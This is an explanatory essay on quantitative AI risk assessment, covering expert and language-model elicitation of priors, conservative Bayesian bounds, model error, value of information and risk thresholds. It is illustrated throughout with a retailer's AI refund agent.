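1. Investigate. Each expert studies the risk model and background material alone, then gives a first estimate of every quantity with written reasons.
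2. Discuss. The organisers collect the estimates and lead a discussion of the points on which the experts disagree most.
3. Estimate. Each expert gives a second estimate. Nobody has to change their mind, and the group doesn't have to agree.
4. Aggregate. The organisers combine the second estimates.

Experts may discover during the discussion that they have answered different questions. In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, an exchange on the forum LessWrong, one modeller writes that experts often interpret a question differently even when it concerns a very narrow step. For example, two experts may agree about how the refund agent's filter behaves but disagree about its miss rate because only one of them counts a payment flagged an hour late as a miss.

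For each quantity, the expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess, then states a confidence between 50% and 100% that the true value lies in that range. This order is meant to reduce overconfidence, since people who start with a best guess tend to stay close to it.

### From a stated range to a Beta distribution

Suppose an expert's best guess is that the filter misses 5.6% of harmful payments, and the expert is 90% confident that the true rate is between 2% and 23%. A Beta distribution whose most likely value is m has the form Beta(1 + mk, 1 + (1 − m)k), where a larger k makes the curve narrower. The modeller sets m to 5.6% and raises k until the range contains 90% of the probability. This happens at k = 18, which gives Beta(2, 18), the prior that the retailer's team has used for the filter from the start.

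The expert's stated confidence has a large effect on the prior. An expert who was 96% confident in the same range would get Beta(3, 35), which counts as 38 imaginary trials instead of 20. One who was only 60% confident would get roughly Beta(1.2, 5), which counts as about 6 trials and has a mean of 20% instead of 10%, although the range and the best guess are the same. So if an expert claims 90% confidence when only 60% is justified, the prior's expected miss rate is half what it should be.

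Data can correct this error. After the test in which the filter missed 1 of 50 planted payments, the 60% prior gives an estimate of 4.0% and the 90% prior gives 4.3%. The error remains for a quantity that nobody can test, such as the number of criminals who will try a new kind of attack.

### Experts who disagree

A second expert might distrust the filter and give Beta(8, 12), with a mean of 40%. The retailer could average the two sets of parameters, which gives Beta(5, 15), or it could keep both curves and give each half the weight, which statisticians call a mixture. SaferAI's simulation samples from a mixture because it picks one expert at random for each run.

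Both methods give a mean miss rate of 25%, so they make the same forecast for one payment, but their estimates differ once data arrive. Beta(5, 15) is centred between the two experts' best guesses and describes an opinion that neither of them holds. Suppose the filter is tested on ten planted payments and catches them all. That result had a probability of 42% under the first expert's prior and 1.8% under the second's, so Bayes' rule changes their weights from 50:50 to 96:4. The mixture's estimate falls to 7.5%, while the averaged prior still gives 16.7% because it no longer contains two separate opinions to reweight.

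SaferAI weights every expert equally and has no outcomes to adjust the weights with. The final distribution therefore keeps the experts' disagreement. This represents the group's beliefs fairly, but it lets one extreme expert determine the mean. If eight experts expect $1 million of damage a year and a ninth expects $100 million, the mean is $12 million and the median is $1 million. For this reason, SaferAI shows experts the median during the discussion step.

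### The burden on experts

Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate one ransomware model, which was demanding work. Each expert read a description of a hacking task, imagined a language model for which this was the hardest task it could solve more than 90% of the time, and estimated how often criminals with access to that model would complete a given step of the attack. SaferAI aims for about five tasks of increasing difficulty per quantity. With ten quantities, five tasks per quantity and four answers per task, an expert would have to supply 200 numbers in each round.

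According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, building one model can take up to a month of part-time work from people with a rare combination of skills. To reduce the work, the modellers don't ask about AI's effect on steps that already succeed more than 85% of the time. They also let experts answer the questions in their own time, give them simple calibration exercises, and bring in skilled forecasters to question their reasoning. The modeller on LessWrong leaves out dependence between quantities partly because experts would have to estimate the extra parameters.

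The nine experts varied greatly in how confident they were about their own uncertainty. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%. An expert who thinks AI will greatly help with a step that succeeds 60% of the time can raise that estimate by at most two-thirds, but can multiply the number of attackers by any amount. Disagreement also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder, so it was largest for the most capable AI systems.

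### Experts played by a language model

Because of this burden, SaferAI used simulated experts for its other eight models. It gave a language model five detailed profiles, one of them an active "red team operator" with practical knowledge of what works in real companies. For each profile, the language model first analyses the benchmark task and what solving it would imply about an AI system's abilities. It then sets a plausible range, criticises its own reasoning and gives a final estimate. SaferAI also tells it in the prompt that it has been overconfident in the past. The modellers take the arithmetic mean of the five estimates.

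The modellers ran four tests of this method before scaling it up. The simulated experts could judge the difficulty of hacking tasks from their descriptions, with difficulty measured by how long the fastest human team had taken. Their estimates of how much AI helps attackers rose with the difficulty of the tasks an AI system could solve. The estimates also changed in the right direction when the attacker became more skilled or the defences stronger. They closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts, in both trend and reasoning. In a separate check, the modellers based the estimates on one benchmark and then on another that measures similar abilities, and the results were within 3.6 percentage points of each other.

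Only the first of these tests compares the simulated experts with a known answer, and it concerns puzzle difficulty. An estimator whose probabilities were all double the true values could still respond correctly to stronger attackers, and could give the same wrong answer for both benchmarks. The match with one human group is hard to interpret because the model did not match a second group.

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, measured how far apart the estimates of such groups can be. (Fritz is also an author of SaferAI's cyberattack report, so the work is not fully independent.) Two panels of human experts had estimated how likely attackers were to develop working malware with the help of AI systems of five levels of ability. Their estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. A panel of simulated experts based on GPT-5.1 differed from the first human panel by only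 5.0 points, and therefore from the second by at least 11.6. Nobody can observe the true probability, so the comparison cannot show which panel was closer to it.

### Agreement between prompts and calibration

Lorenz and Fritz also measured how much the choice of profile affects the estimates. In the first round, two profiles played by the same model differed by 2.4 points per question on average, while the same profile played by two models differed by 4.8. After a round of feedback, the difference between profiles fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4. The feedback contained no new facts, so the profiles' close agreement afterwards is no reason for more confidence. As with the 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, averaging the profiles cannot remove an error that they share. Lorenz and Fritz recommend treating first-round disagreement and disagreement between models as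 signs of uncertainty.

Their best evidence on accuracy comes from a test with known answers, in which they hid one AI agent's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked a panel of five simulated experts to estimate it from the other agents' results. Across three benchmarks, panels based on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 points on average, while guessing the other agents' average gave errors of 12 to 20 points. The estimates lost most or all of their value when the researchers removed the names of the agents and benchmarks, so the panels were relying on what they knew about particular models. Memory of published scores could explain part of the panels' accuracy on Cybench, since an early version appeared before both models' training data ended, but the other two benchmarks came out later.

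The ranges were much worse than the estimates. They contained the true success rate in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. This is a serious weakness when building a prior, because the width of the range determines how many imaginary trials the prior counts as. SaferAI also found that its simulated experts were less uncertain than its human ones, especially about highly capable AI. A retailer that uses a language model in this way should first test it on questions with known answers, count how often its ranges contain the answer, and use that frequency in place of the stated confidence when fitting the Beta distribution.

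Filling in a missing benchmark score is also easier than answering most risk questions. One of the largest errors occurred when the hidden agent was better than all the agents the panel could see, and AI risk estimates often require this kind of extrapolation. In a replication of a 2019 study of sea-level rise, the simulated panels' median estimate of the ice sheets' contribution by 2050 under high warming was about 65 mm, roughly half the human experts' 120 mm.

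The written reasons did help find one error. For a question about ransom payments, the briefing stated that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay give $550,000. Most of the simulated experts started from the product, $165,000, although the question was about the payment from a victim who pays. A risk model with a separate step for the probability of payment would have counted the 30% twice. After the researchers reworded the question, the GPT-5.1 panel came within 6% of the human median.

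### The least favourable prior

The expert on the filter gave a range, a best guess and a confidence, and the retailer's choice of the Beta family determined the rest of the prior distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids adding such assumptions. The assessor states only a partial belief and then uses whichever prior consistent with it gives the least favourable posterior.

Suppose the retailer is 90% confident that the harm rate x is at most 1 in 10,000, and will say nothing more about it. The agent then completes n tasks without a loss, which has probability (1 − x)ⁿ. This probability falls as x rises. The prior that gives the lowest final confidence makes the clean record as unlikely as possible within the acceptable range and as likely as possible outside it. It therefore puts 90% of the probability at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 10% at a rate barely above that. The clean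 record is almost equally likely under both rates, so the likelihood ratio is practically 1 and the confidence is still 90% even after ten billion clean tasks.

Most other priors that agree with the stated belief would lead to higher confidence. The result means only that the belief alone does not guarantee any increase. For a stricter claim, such as a rate of at most 5 in 100,000, the guaranteed confidence is zero, because the entire 90% could lie between the two bounds. (The theorem printed by Zhao and colleagues also gives zero when the claim and the belief use the same bound, but the direct calculation gives 90%.)

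The result improves if the retailer can defend a stricter belief than the claim it wants to make. Suppose it is 90% confident that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000, and wants to claim that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000. The least favourable prior now puts 90% at 1 in 100,000 and 10% just above 1 in 10,000. A clean record is more likely at the lower rate, and by the odds form of Bayes' rule,

posterior odds = (0.9 / 0.1) × [(1 − 0.00001) / (1 − 0.0001)]ⁿ

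The bracket raised to the power n is close to e^(0.00009n). After 10,000 clean tasks it is 2.46, so the odds rise from 9 to 22 and the confidence rises to at least 95.7%. After 30,000 clean tasks it is 14.9, and the confidence is at least 99.3%.

| The retailer is 90% confident in a rate of at most | Confidence in 1 in 10,000 after 10,000 clean tasks | After 30,000 | Clean tasks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
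| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 90% | no number is enough |
| 5 in 100,000 | 93.7% | 97.6% | 14,900 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 95.7% | 99.3% | 8,300 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 96.0% | 99.4% | 7,500 |

Believing the rate is 1 in a million rather than 1 in 100,000 changes the result little, because a clean record of this length is nearly certain at either rate. By comparison, the rule of three requires about 30,000 clean tasks for classical 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

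A single loss can sharply reduce confidence. If the agent causes one loss in 30,000 tasks, the least favourable prior puts the 90% at the lowest rate it can, since a loss is very unlikely there. If that rate could be zero, the loss would be impossible if the agent's true rate were acceptable, so confidence would fall to zero. Zhao and colleagues therefore ask the assessor for a floor, the lowest rate that is realistic given, for example, hardware faults. With a floor of 1 in a million, the retailer's confidence falls from 99.3% to 64%. With a floor of 1 in 10 million, it falls to 15%. Because a lower floor reduces confidence even though it allows for a safer agent, the retailer should report the floor along with the confidence.

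### The application to self-driving cars

Zhao and colleagues developed this version of the method in 2020 for self-driving cars. US drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Suppose a company aims for a rate 100 times lower and wants 95% confidence that its car is at least as safe as a human driver. The classical method requires 275 million miles without a death. The conservative method requires 69 million if the company starts with 90% confidence that it has met its goal, and 476 million if it starts with 10% confidence.

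After one death, the advantage disappears. To support a bound of 4.12 deaths per billion miles, the conservative method requires 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion for a uniform prior. Part of this difference comes from the chosen floor of 1 death in 10¹⁵ miles. With a floor of 1 in 10¹², the method would require about 2.2 billion miles.

The method can also carry evidence over to a new version of a system. If the old car has driven 69 million miles without a death, and the company is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further driving to support the same claim. If the company is 99% certain, the new version needs another 19 million miles. At 80% certainty it needs about 170 million, more than the 69 million it would need if the company ignored the old car and started with 90% confidence in the new one.

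### Several statements and other questions

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends the method to an assessor who gives probabilities for several ranges of the failure rate. It solves for a different quantity, the probability that the software handles its next tasks without a failure.

Each extra statement rules out some unfavourable priors. If the retailer is 90% confident in a rate of at most 1 in 100,000 and 99% confident in at most 1 in 10,000, then 10,000 clean tasks raise its confidence in the second bound to at least 99.6%. With more and narrower ranges, the result approaches that of ordinary Bayesian inference with a complete prior.

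The least favourable prior depends on the question. Suppose the retailer makes only the first statement and, after 10,000 clean tasks, asks for the probability that the next 10,000 will also be clean. The least favourable prior then puts the doubtful 10% at about 8 in 100,000, a rate low enough to be compatible with the clean record but high enough to cause losses later. The probability is therefore at least 88%. Reusing the prior from the earlier calculation, with the 10% just above 1 in 10,000, gives a slightly higher figure. The error is tiny here, but Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing a prior in this way always makes the result too optimistic.

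### Objections to the worst case

The most cautious prior allows an agent only two possible harm rates, exactly 1 in 100,000 or just above 1 in 10,000, and nobody believes that these are the only possibilities. Salako and Muhammad reply that the assessor's beliefs are contained in the partial statement, and that the prior serves only to calculate a limit. This is a good answer as long as the retailer reports "at least 95.7%" and does not treat 95.7% as its actual confidence.

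A retailer that used only the worst case might still pay for much more testing than its real beliefs would justify. Suppose it spreads its 90% evenly on a logarithmic scale between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100,000, and the remaining 10% evenly on the same scale from 1 in 100,000 up to 1. This prior agrees with the same partial belief, but after 10,000 clean tasks it leaves a 0.2% probability that the rate is above 1 in 10,000, compared with 4.3% in the worst case.

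A more serious difficulty is that the retailer must justify the initial 90% confidence. The conservative method protects the retailer from assumptions about the shape of the prior, but it takes this confidence as given. If it should have been 60%, the guaranteed confidence after 10,000 clean tasks would be 79% instead of 95.7%, and if it should have been 10%, the result would be 21%. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the initial figure on the share of similar systems, developed and checked in a similar way, that later proved as safe as intended. If 18 of 20 earlier agents had done so, a uniform prior on that share would give 86% for the next one. But showing that a single agent's rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean tasks by the rule of three, and few developers will have such records for 20 agents. Without them, the 90% comes from expert judgement, which is often overconfident.

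### Reporting several priors

An assessor can also calculate the result under several priors and publish all the results. The table lists them for the refund agent after 10,000 clean tasks. The figures in the last two rows are limits for each question separately.

| Starting belief | Probability that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Estimated losses per million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 63% | 100 |
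| Jeffreys' prior | 84% | 50 |
| Separate tests of the three layers | over 99.9% | 5.7 |
| 90% confident in at most 1 in 10,000 | at least 90% | at most 104 |
| 90% confident in at most 1 in 100,000 | at least 95.7% | at most 14 |

The "most cautious" prior is the most cautious only among priors consistent with the same stated belief. Both partial beliefs lead to more confidence than the uniform prior, which assigns a probability of only 0.01% to the rate being at most 1 in 10,000. The five rows of the table differ widely because the conclusion depends heavily on the choice of prior.

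An assessor who lists priors to test may leave out one that would change the conclusion, by accident or because they prefer a certain answer. The conservative method avoids this by covering every prior that agrees with the stated belief, but it gives only the lowest confidence those priors allow. Robust Bayesian analysis, a related approach, gives both the lowest and the highest. For the belief in 1 in 100,000, the confidence after 10,000 clean tasks could range from 95.7% to practically 100%.

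*Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2018) uses a set of priors in which both the mean and the number of imaginary trials can vary. Suppose the retailer thinks that the filter's average miss rate is between 5% and 15%, and that this belief should count as much as 10 to 40 trials. If the filter misses 5 of 50 planted payments, the estimate lies between 7.8% and 12.2%. If it misses 20 of 50, far more than expected, the estimate lies between 24% and 36%. This is wider than the original range of 10 percentage points, so the retailer can see that its beliefs conflict with the test. A single Beta prior would have combined the two into one estimate without showing the conflict.

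## What a decision maker can read from the posterior

Before launching the refund agent, the retailer has to decide whether to buy another safeguard. It has no operating record yet, only tests of the attempt rate, the filter and the reviewer, which gave an estimate of 6.0 losses per million tasks. That estimate is the mean of a posterior distribution, and some decisions need a different number from the same distribution.

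### The probability of a frequency

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) uses "frequency" for how often something would happen in a long series of trials and "probability" for a degree of confidence. The agent's loss rate is a frequency that the retailer doesn't know, so the posterior spreads probability over its possible values. The paper calls this a "probability of frequency".

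The posterior is conditional on a model, a prior and data. The model here assumes that a loss requires an attempt and two misses, and that the test payments resemble real ones. Someone who rejects the model has no reason to accept the posterior. Kaplan and Garrick argue that two rational people with the same evidence must arrive at the same distribution, but this is true only if the evidence includes everything their priors are based on.

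| Summary of the posterior | Losses per million tasks |
|---|---|
| Median | 4.4 |
| Mean | 6.0 |
| 90th percentile | 12 |
| 95th percentile | 16 |

The posterior mean is the right figure for a budget. At $5,000 per loss and a million tasks a year, it gives an expected cost of about $30,000 a year. The median would give $22,000, which is too low on average because the distribution has a long upper tail. The mean is also the probability that the next task will end in a loss.

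The true rate is equally likely to be above or below the posterior median. A forecaster should report the median if overestimates and underestimates of the same size are equally bad, and an error twice as large is twice as bad.

An upper percentile is appropriate when underestimating is worse than overestimating. Suppose the retailer sets money aside for next year's losses, and each dollar of shortfall costs it 19 times as much as each dollar left idle. The best reserve is then the 95th percentile, because 19/(19 + 1) is 95%. The number of losses varies by chance even at a known rate, so the retailer needs a percentile of that number rather than of the rate. The 95th percentile is about 17 losses, or $85,000.

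If there is a 95% probability that the long-run rate is below 16 per million, the remaining 5% is the probability that the rate is above that. It is not the chance of harm, which depends on the number of tasks. A single task has a 0.0006% chance of causing a loss, while a year of a million tasks has about a 92% chance of at least one loss.

The retailer can multiply a loss rate by its number of tasks and the cost of each loss, which it cannot do with a composite score such as CORTEX's.

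### Errors in the model

The 95% credible interval, 0.6 to 20 losses per million tasks, covers doubt about the three rates but not doubt about the model. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability of catastrophe is really the probability given that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound,

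P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The reader's overall probability should be just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, with almost all of it coming from the possibility of a flaw.

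The retailer tested its filter and its reviewer separately, outside the live system. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a configuration error will let refunds bypass both of them in live use. Both barriers would then fail on every attempt, and the loss rate would equal the attempt rate, which has a posterior mean of 833 per million tasks. The expected loss rate is therefore

0.95 × 6.0 + 0.05 × 833 = 47 losses per million tasks

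Almost 90% of this comes from the bypass, which the credible interval leaves out. A milder flaw would raise the estimate much less. If the 5% were instead the chance that hard cases let 4.25% of attempts past both barriers, as in the earlier example of correlated misses, the estimate would rise only to 7.4.

Ord and colleagues separately consider the probability of a flaw in the theory, the model and the calculations. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 had an adequate theory, but their model left out a reaction with lithium-7, and the bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. A spacecraft sent to Mars was lost in 1999 because one program used imperial units where another expected metric ones. In hospitals, where staff have good reason to be careful, about 1% to 2% of drug administrations involve a dosing error. One statistical model puts the share of biomedical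 papers that would be retracted under close scrutiny at 0.1% to 1%, and a paper can contain a serious error without being retracted.

These figures come from other fields, so they do not establish the error rate of AI risk models, but they make it hard to believe that a long argument has less than a 1 in a million chance of containing a mistake. Ord and colleagues cite a particle collider safety analysis that needed about 30 steps to conclude that the risk was below 2 in a billion per year. A 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that the argument was flawed.

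The same problem arises when courts review risky experiments. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a physicist who spoke of disaster probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰. At that level, the chance that the analysis is wrong matters far more than the estimate.

A flaw might mean that the true risk is lower than estimated, but Ord and colleagues argue that almost any alternative to an extremely low estimate is higher. In the refund example, too, a flaw can raise the estimate much more than it can lower it. If a flaw meant no losses at all, the 5% chance of one would lower the estimate from 6.0 to 5.7, whereas the bypass raises it to 47.

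More seriously, P(X | not A) has to come from judgement. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that, for the Large Hadron Collider, almost nobody would claim to know its value. The retailer is in a better position because losses cannot exceed attempts. A second argument can also help if its errors are independent of those in the first. The collider's defenders argued that any black holes would evaporate, that stable ones probably could not shed their charge, and that even stable, neutral ones would grow too slowly to threaten the Earth. A disaster would require all three arguments to fail.

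Ord and colleagues argue that, without a plausible mechanism, not dropping a pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster as dropping it, so the two risks cancel out. They were answering some readers' worry that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. The risk from the retailer's bypass doesn't cancel out, because it has a plausible mechanism and no matching danger offsets it.

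Kaplan and Garrick partly address the problem by adding an "other" category for scenarios that nobody has thought of, like the leak in a noisy-OR gate. An assessor can estimate its frequency from the record so far, in which no such scenario has occurred. The category covers missing scenarios, but not errors in the model's arithmetic or structure. They also point out that every option has unlisted scenarios. If the retailer rejected the agent and had staff issue refunds instead, it could still lose money in ways it had not foreseen.

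### A purchase that depends on model error

Suppose a supplier offers a control that costs $60,000 a year and halves the losses, whether or not refunds bypass the other barriers.

| Estimate used | Losses per million tasks | Annual cost of losses | Annual saving from control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model assumed correct | 6.0 | $30,000 | $15,000 |
| 5% chance of a bypass included | 47 | $237,000 | $118,000 |

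The control is worth buying only on the second estimate. The retailer breaks even at 24 losses per million tasks, which corresponds to a 2.2% chance of a bypass. A more cautious figure from the original posterior would not have justified the purchase, since the control would save only $51,000 even at the upper end of the credible interval.

The conclusion also depends on the new control working when the other barriers fail. If the configuration error let refunds bypass this control too, the control would save less than $15,000 a year.

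### From a posterior to a decision

Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, states that a decision requires a set of options, an evaluation of each option's outcomes and a value judgement on those outcomes. Risk assessment provides only the evaluation. The argument for buying the control needs several premises:

1. The expected loss rate is 47 per million tasks.
2. Each loss costs $5,000, and the control has no other costs or benefits.
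3. The retailer should choose the option with the lowest expected cost, provided that it stays within any limit on acceptable risk.
4. The people making the choice are entitled to accept the remaining risk.
5. No other available option is better, including waiting for more data.

The posterior and the allowance for model error determine only the loss rate. The decision also depends on the loss function, which gives the cost of each outcome and can reverse the decision. Suppose the control also delays 1,000 genuine refunds a year, and the retailer values the lost goodwill from each delay at $100. The control's total cost rises to $160,000, which is more than it saves. A retailer that cared less about delays could accept the same posterior and buy the control.

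Kaplan and Garrick argue that no risk is acceptable in isolation, because a reasonable person accepts a risk only in return for a benefit. Kaplan criticises regulators for setting "speed limits" on risk instead of asking which option is best. Suppose the retailer's limit is 20 losses per million tasks. An agent that causes 19 would pass even if a $100 change could halve the losses, while one that causes 21 would fail even if it replaced staff who cause 60.

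This is a strong argument when one organisation receives the benefits and bears the losses. It is weaker when other people bear the losses, since a developer that does the weighing itself may count its own revenue in full and the harm to others only in part. Kaplan answers that regulators should represent the whole community's interests in the decision. Outsiders can check a published limit more easily than a full comparison of options. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* cites aviation, where the US regulator requires that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours.

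The data cannot determine where such a limit should be. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* calls defining intolerable risk a societal challenge, not a statistical one. It adds that people rarely choose to be exposed to AI-enabled cyberattacks, and that public opinion may take a long time to influence safety standards. Touzet and colleagues also leave the level of risk tolerance to policymakers. The retailer's board can accept a loss of the company's own money, but it has less authority to accept a risk that the agent will expose customers' bank details.

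### When more data are worth their cost

More data are valuable only if they could change the decision. The value of information is the expected loss from the best choice now minus the expected loss from the best choice after learning the result. Data are worth collecting if they cost less than this value.

With a 5% chance of a bypass, the retailer should buy the control. But there is a 95% chance that the barriers work, in which case the control costs $60,000 and saves only $15,000, a net loss of $45,000. Finding out for certain whether the barriers work before buying the control would therefore be worth 95% of $45,000, or about $43,000.

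By contrast, if the retailer were sure that the model was correct, learning the exact loss rate would be worth only about $250. The rate has a 1.4% probability of exceeding the break-even point of 24 per million, and if it does, it probably isn't far above it. As calculated earlier, further filter tests would narrow the credible interval more than tests of any other layer, but they would hardly affect this purchase.

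The retailer could instead run a pilot of 10,000 tasks in the live system. If refunds bypass both barriers, about eight losses should occur. The table gives the results if the log shows no losses. These results depend on the share of losses that the log records.

| Share of losses that reach the log | Chance of a bypass after a clean pilot | Expected losses per million tasks | Buy the control? |
|---|---|---|---|
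| 100% | 0.04% | 5.8 | No |
| 20% | 1.2% | 14 | No |
| 5% | 3.4% | 32 | Yes |

A clean log is also evidence of a lower attempt rate, which the table takes into account. Eight losses would cost about $42,000, but with a 5% chance of a bypass, the pilot's expected cost is only about $2,100. A developer assessing a risk of mass casualties cannot run this kind of pilot and has to look for evidence that doesn't require the harm to occur.

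### When averages mislead

The example so far assumes that every loss costs $5,000. Suppose instead that 99% of losses cost $1,000 and 1% cost $401,000. The mean is still $5,000, so the expected annual cost and the case for the control stay the same. But even if the barriers work as modelled, the retailer now has a 5.6% chance each year of at least one loss of $401,000. If a loss that large would bankrupt a company, the company should not treat the risk like a predictable bill of $30,000. For this reason, Kaplan and Garrick reject the definition of risk as probability times consequence, which treats a rare disaster and a frequent small loss as equal when their averages match.

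The mean is also hard to estimate from records. In this example, there is a 61% chance that 50 recorded losses would include none of the large ones. Their average would then be $1,000, a fifth of the true mean.

Some losses have even heavier tails. If losses ten times as large are a tenth as frequent, losses between $1,000 and $10,000 add as much to the mean as those between $1 million and $10 million. Each further tenfold band adds the same amount, so the mean depends on the largest loss the modeller allows.

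Financial firms often use measures of the tail instead. Value at risk (VaR) at 95% is the loss that a company has a 95% chance of not exceeding. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the cases beyond that point. In the refund example, the annual VaR is below $50,000 at the 94% level and above $400,000 at the 95% level, so a small change in the level can determine whether VaR reflects the large loss. The 95% CVaR is about $440,000.

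Dixon (2026), in *Belief at Risk*, proposes a tail measure for AI agents. He distinguishes the uncertainty of an agent's beliefs from the risk of losses when it acts on them. A very uncertain agent can be low-risk if little is at stake, and a confident agent can be dangerous if it is wrong. But his measure multiplies CVaR by the agent's uncertainty, so it falls to zero when the agent is completely confident, no matter how large the potential losses. This conflicts with his distinction, and a company using the measure should report CVaR separately.

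Kaplan and Garrick prefer a curve that gives, for each size of loss, the frequency of losses at least that large. Because the frequencies are uncertain, they draw several curves, such as one for the median and one for the 90th percentile. A decision maker can see whether one option has fewer small losses but more large ones, which a single average would not show.

A firm limit can make the tail less important. Touzet and colleagues surveyed five industries, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all of them combine probability estimates with fixed requirements for unacceptable events. The retailer could have its bank refuse any refund above $10,000. Nobody would then need to estimate how often the agent attempts a larger one, as long as the limit works and the agent cannot split a large refund into smaller ones.

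### Imprecise probabilities

The purchase decision depends on the 5% probability assigned to a bypass, and the retailer's engineers may have little basis for that figure. Advocates of imprecise probabilities would let them give a range instead, such as 1% to 10%. The expected loss rate is then between 14 and 89 per million tasks, and the control's net benefit is between −$24,000 and $162,000 a year.

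This range represents the engineers' knowledge more accurately than a single figure, but the retailer still needs a rule for making the decision. One cautious rule compares the worst expected cost of each option. At a 10% chance of a bypass, the total is $282,000 with the control and $443,000 without it, so the retailer should buy the control. But this rule uses only the top of the range, and the engineers may have as little basis for the 10% as they had for the 5%.

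A Bayesian would reply that the retailer has to choose anyway. On the stated costs, declining the control makes sense only if the chance of a bypass is below 2.2%. The engineers can therefore judge whether the chance is above or below that figure, which may be much easier than naming an exact probability.

A Bayesian can also distinguish a well-supported 5% from a guess by giving the guess a wider prior, as with the filter's miss rate. The width affects how much the retailer should revise its estimate after new launches and how valuable more data would be, even if it doesn't affect a purchase the retailer must make today.

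This reply doesn't remove the arbitrariness, since someone also has to choose that prior. A range is most useful in a report for people who may disagree about the prior, and a single probability is most useful when someone has to make the decision. Publishing the range together with the 2.2% break-even point serves both purposes.

### Thresholds and labels in AI risk reports

Most published limits for advanced AI concern what a model can do rather than the probability of harm. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, published in January 2026, reviews AI companies' limits for cyber risk and finds that they generally lack explicit probabilities. Many use words such as "meaningful" or "significant" without defining them. Some contain numbers, such as the limit that Magic, an AI developer, set at a tenfold reduction in an expert attacker's cost of finding new software flaws or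 breaking critical infrastructure. That reduction is measurable, but it doesn't give the probability of such an attack.

Labels such as "low" and "high" have a similar weakness. An assessor might reasonably call both 6 and 47 losses per million tasks "low", although only the second justifies the $60,000 control. If the estimate later doubled, the label might not change. If 40 losses occurred in the first million tasks, that would be strong evidence against the estimate of 6, but it would still be hard to show that "low" had been wrong. A label is useful as a summary only if the report defines it and gives the estimate behind it.

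The January 2026 paper proposes a Bayesian network that ends in a threshold node, with states such as Low, Medium, High and Intolerable. Evidence from benchmarks, red teams, incident data and experts would change the probability of each state. Developers and regulators could use the network to find out which change in capability would bring a model closest to the limit, or which defence would reduce the risk most. Unlike a bare label, the network shows where the evidence enters, but someone still has to define the states and decide what probability of Intolerable should trigger action.

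Suppose the retailer calls fewer than 10 losses per million tasks Low, 10 to 20 Medium, and more than 20 Intolerable.

| State | Probability if the model is correct | With a 5% chance of a bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 84% | 80% |
| Medium | 13% | 12.5% |
| Intolerable | 3% | 7.5% |

If the board requires 95% confidence that the rate is not Intolerable, the agent passes in the first column and fails in the second. A probabilistic limit must therefore specify a tolerated rate, a required level of confidence and a rule for handling model error.

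The proposal is at an early stage. It presents its phishing network as illustrative and states that no standard method exists for turning evaluation results into probabilities. Its sample threshold still contains vague wording, including "a rapid or dramatic shift in the threat landscape". It recommends testing whether such networks agree with red-team results and predict new incidents, which would provide better evidence than experts' approval of the diagram.

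Regulation is moving towards explicit risk models. Touzet and colleagues note that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers to model systemic risks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* lists these risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers estimate the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance.

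Such comparisons need careful wording because, as with SaferAI's simulation, expected annual damage differs from the damage in any one year. If a disaster costing $200 billion has a 1% chance each year, the expected annual damage is $2 billion, although 99 years in 100 have no damage. A regulator could therefore be certain that expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion and still think that damage is unlikely next year.

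### A statement for the retailer's board

A useful report gives the estimate in units that the board can check against later events. It separates the model's result from the allowance for model error, and it states who chose the costs and the limit. The retailer's risk team could write:

> If the safeguards work as well in live use as they did in testing, we expect about 6 unauthorised refunds per million tasks, with a 95% probability that the long-run rate is between 0.6 and 20. This assumes that our test payments resemble real ones and that our model of the safeguards is right. Based on the engineers' judgement, we also see a 5% chance that a configuration error will let refunds bypass both safeguards. Including this possibility raises the estimate to 47 per million, or about $237,000 a year at $5,000 per loss, and accounts for almost 90% of the total. The board requires 95% confidence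 that the rate is no more than 20 per million. We are 92.5% confident, so the agent does not currently meet that requirement. A further control costing $60,000 a year would be worth buying if it halves losses even during a bypass and the chance of a bypass is above 2.2%. We recommend first running a pilot of 10,000 live tasks and checking every refund. If we find no losses, the estimate will fall to about 6 per million, the agent will meet the board's requirement, and the control will not be worth buying. If we find several, we will stop the agent and look for a bypass.
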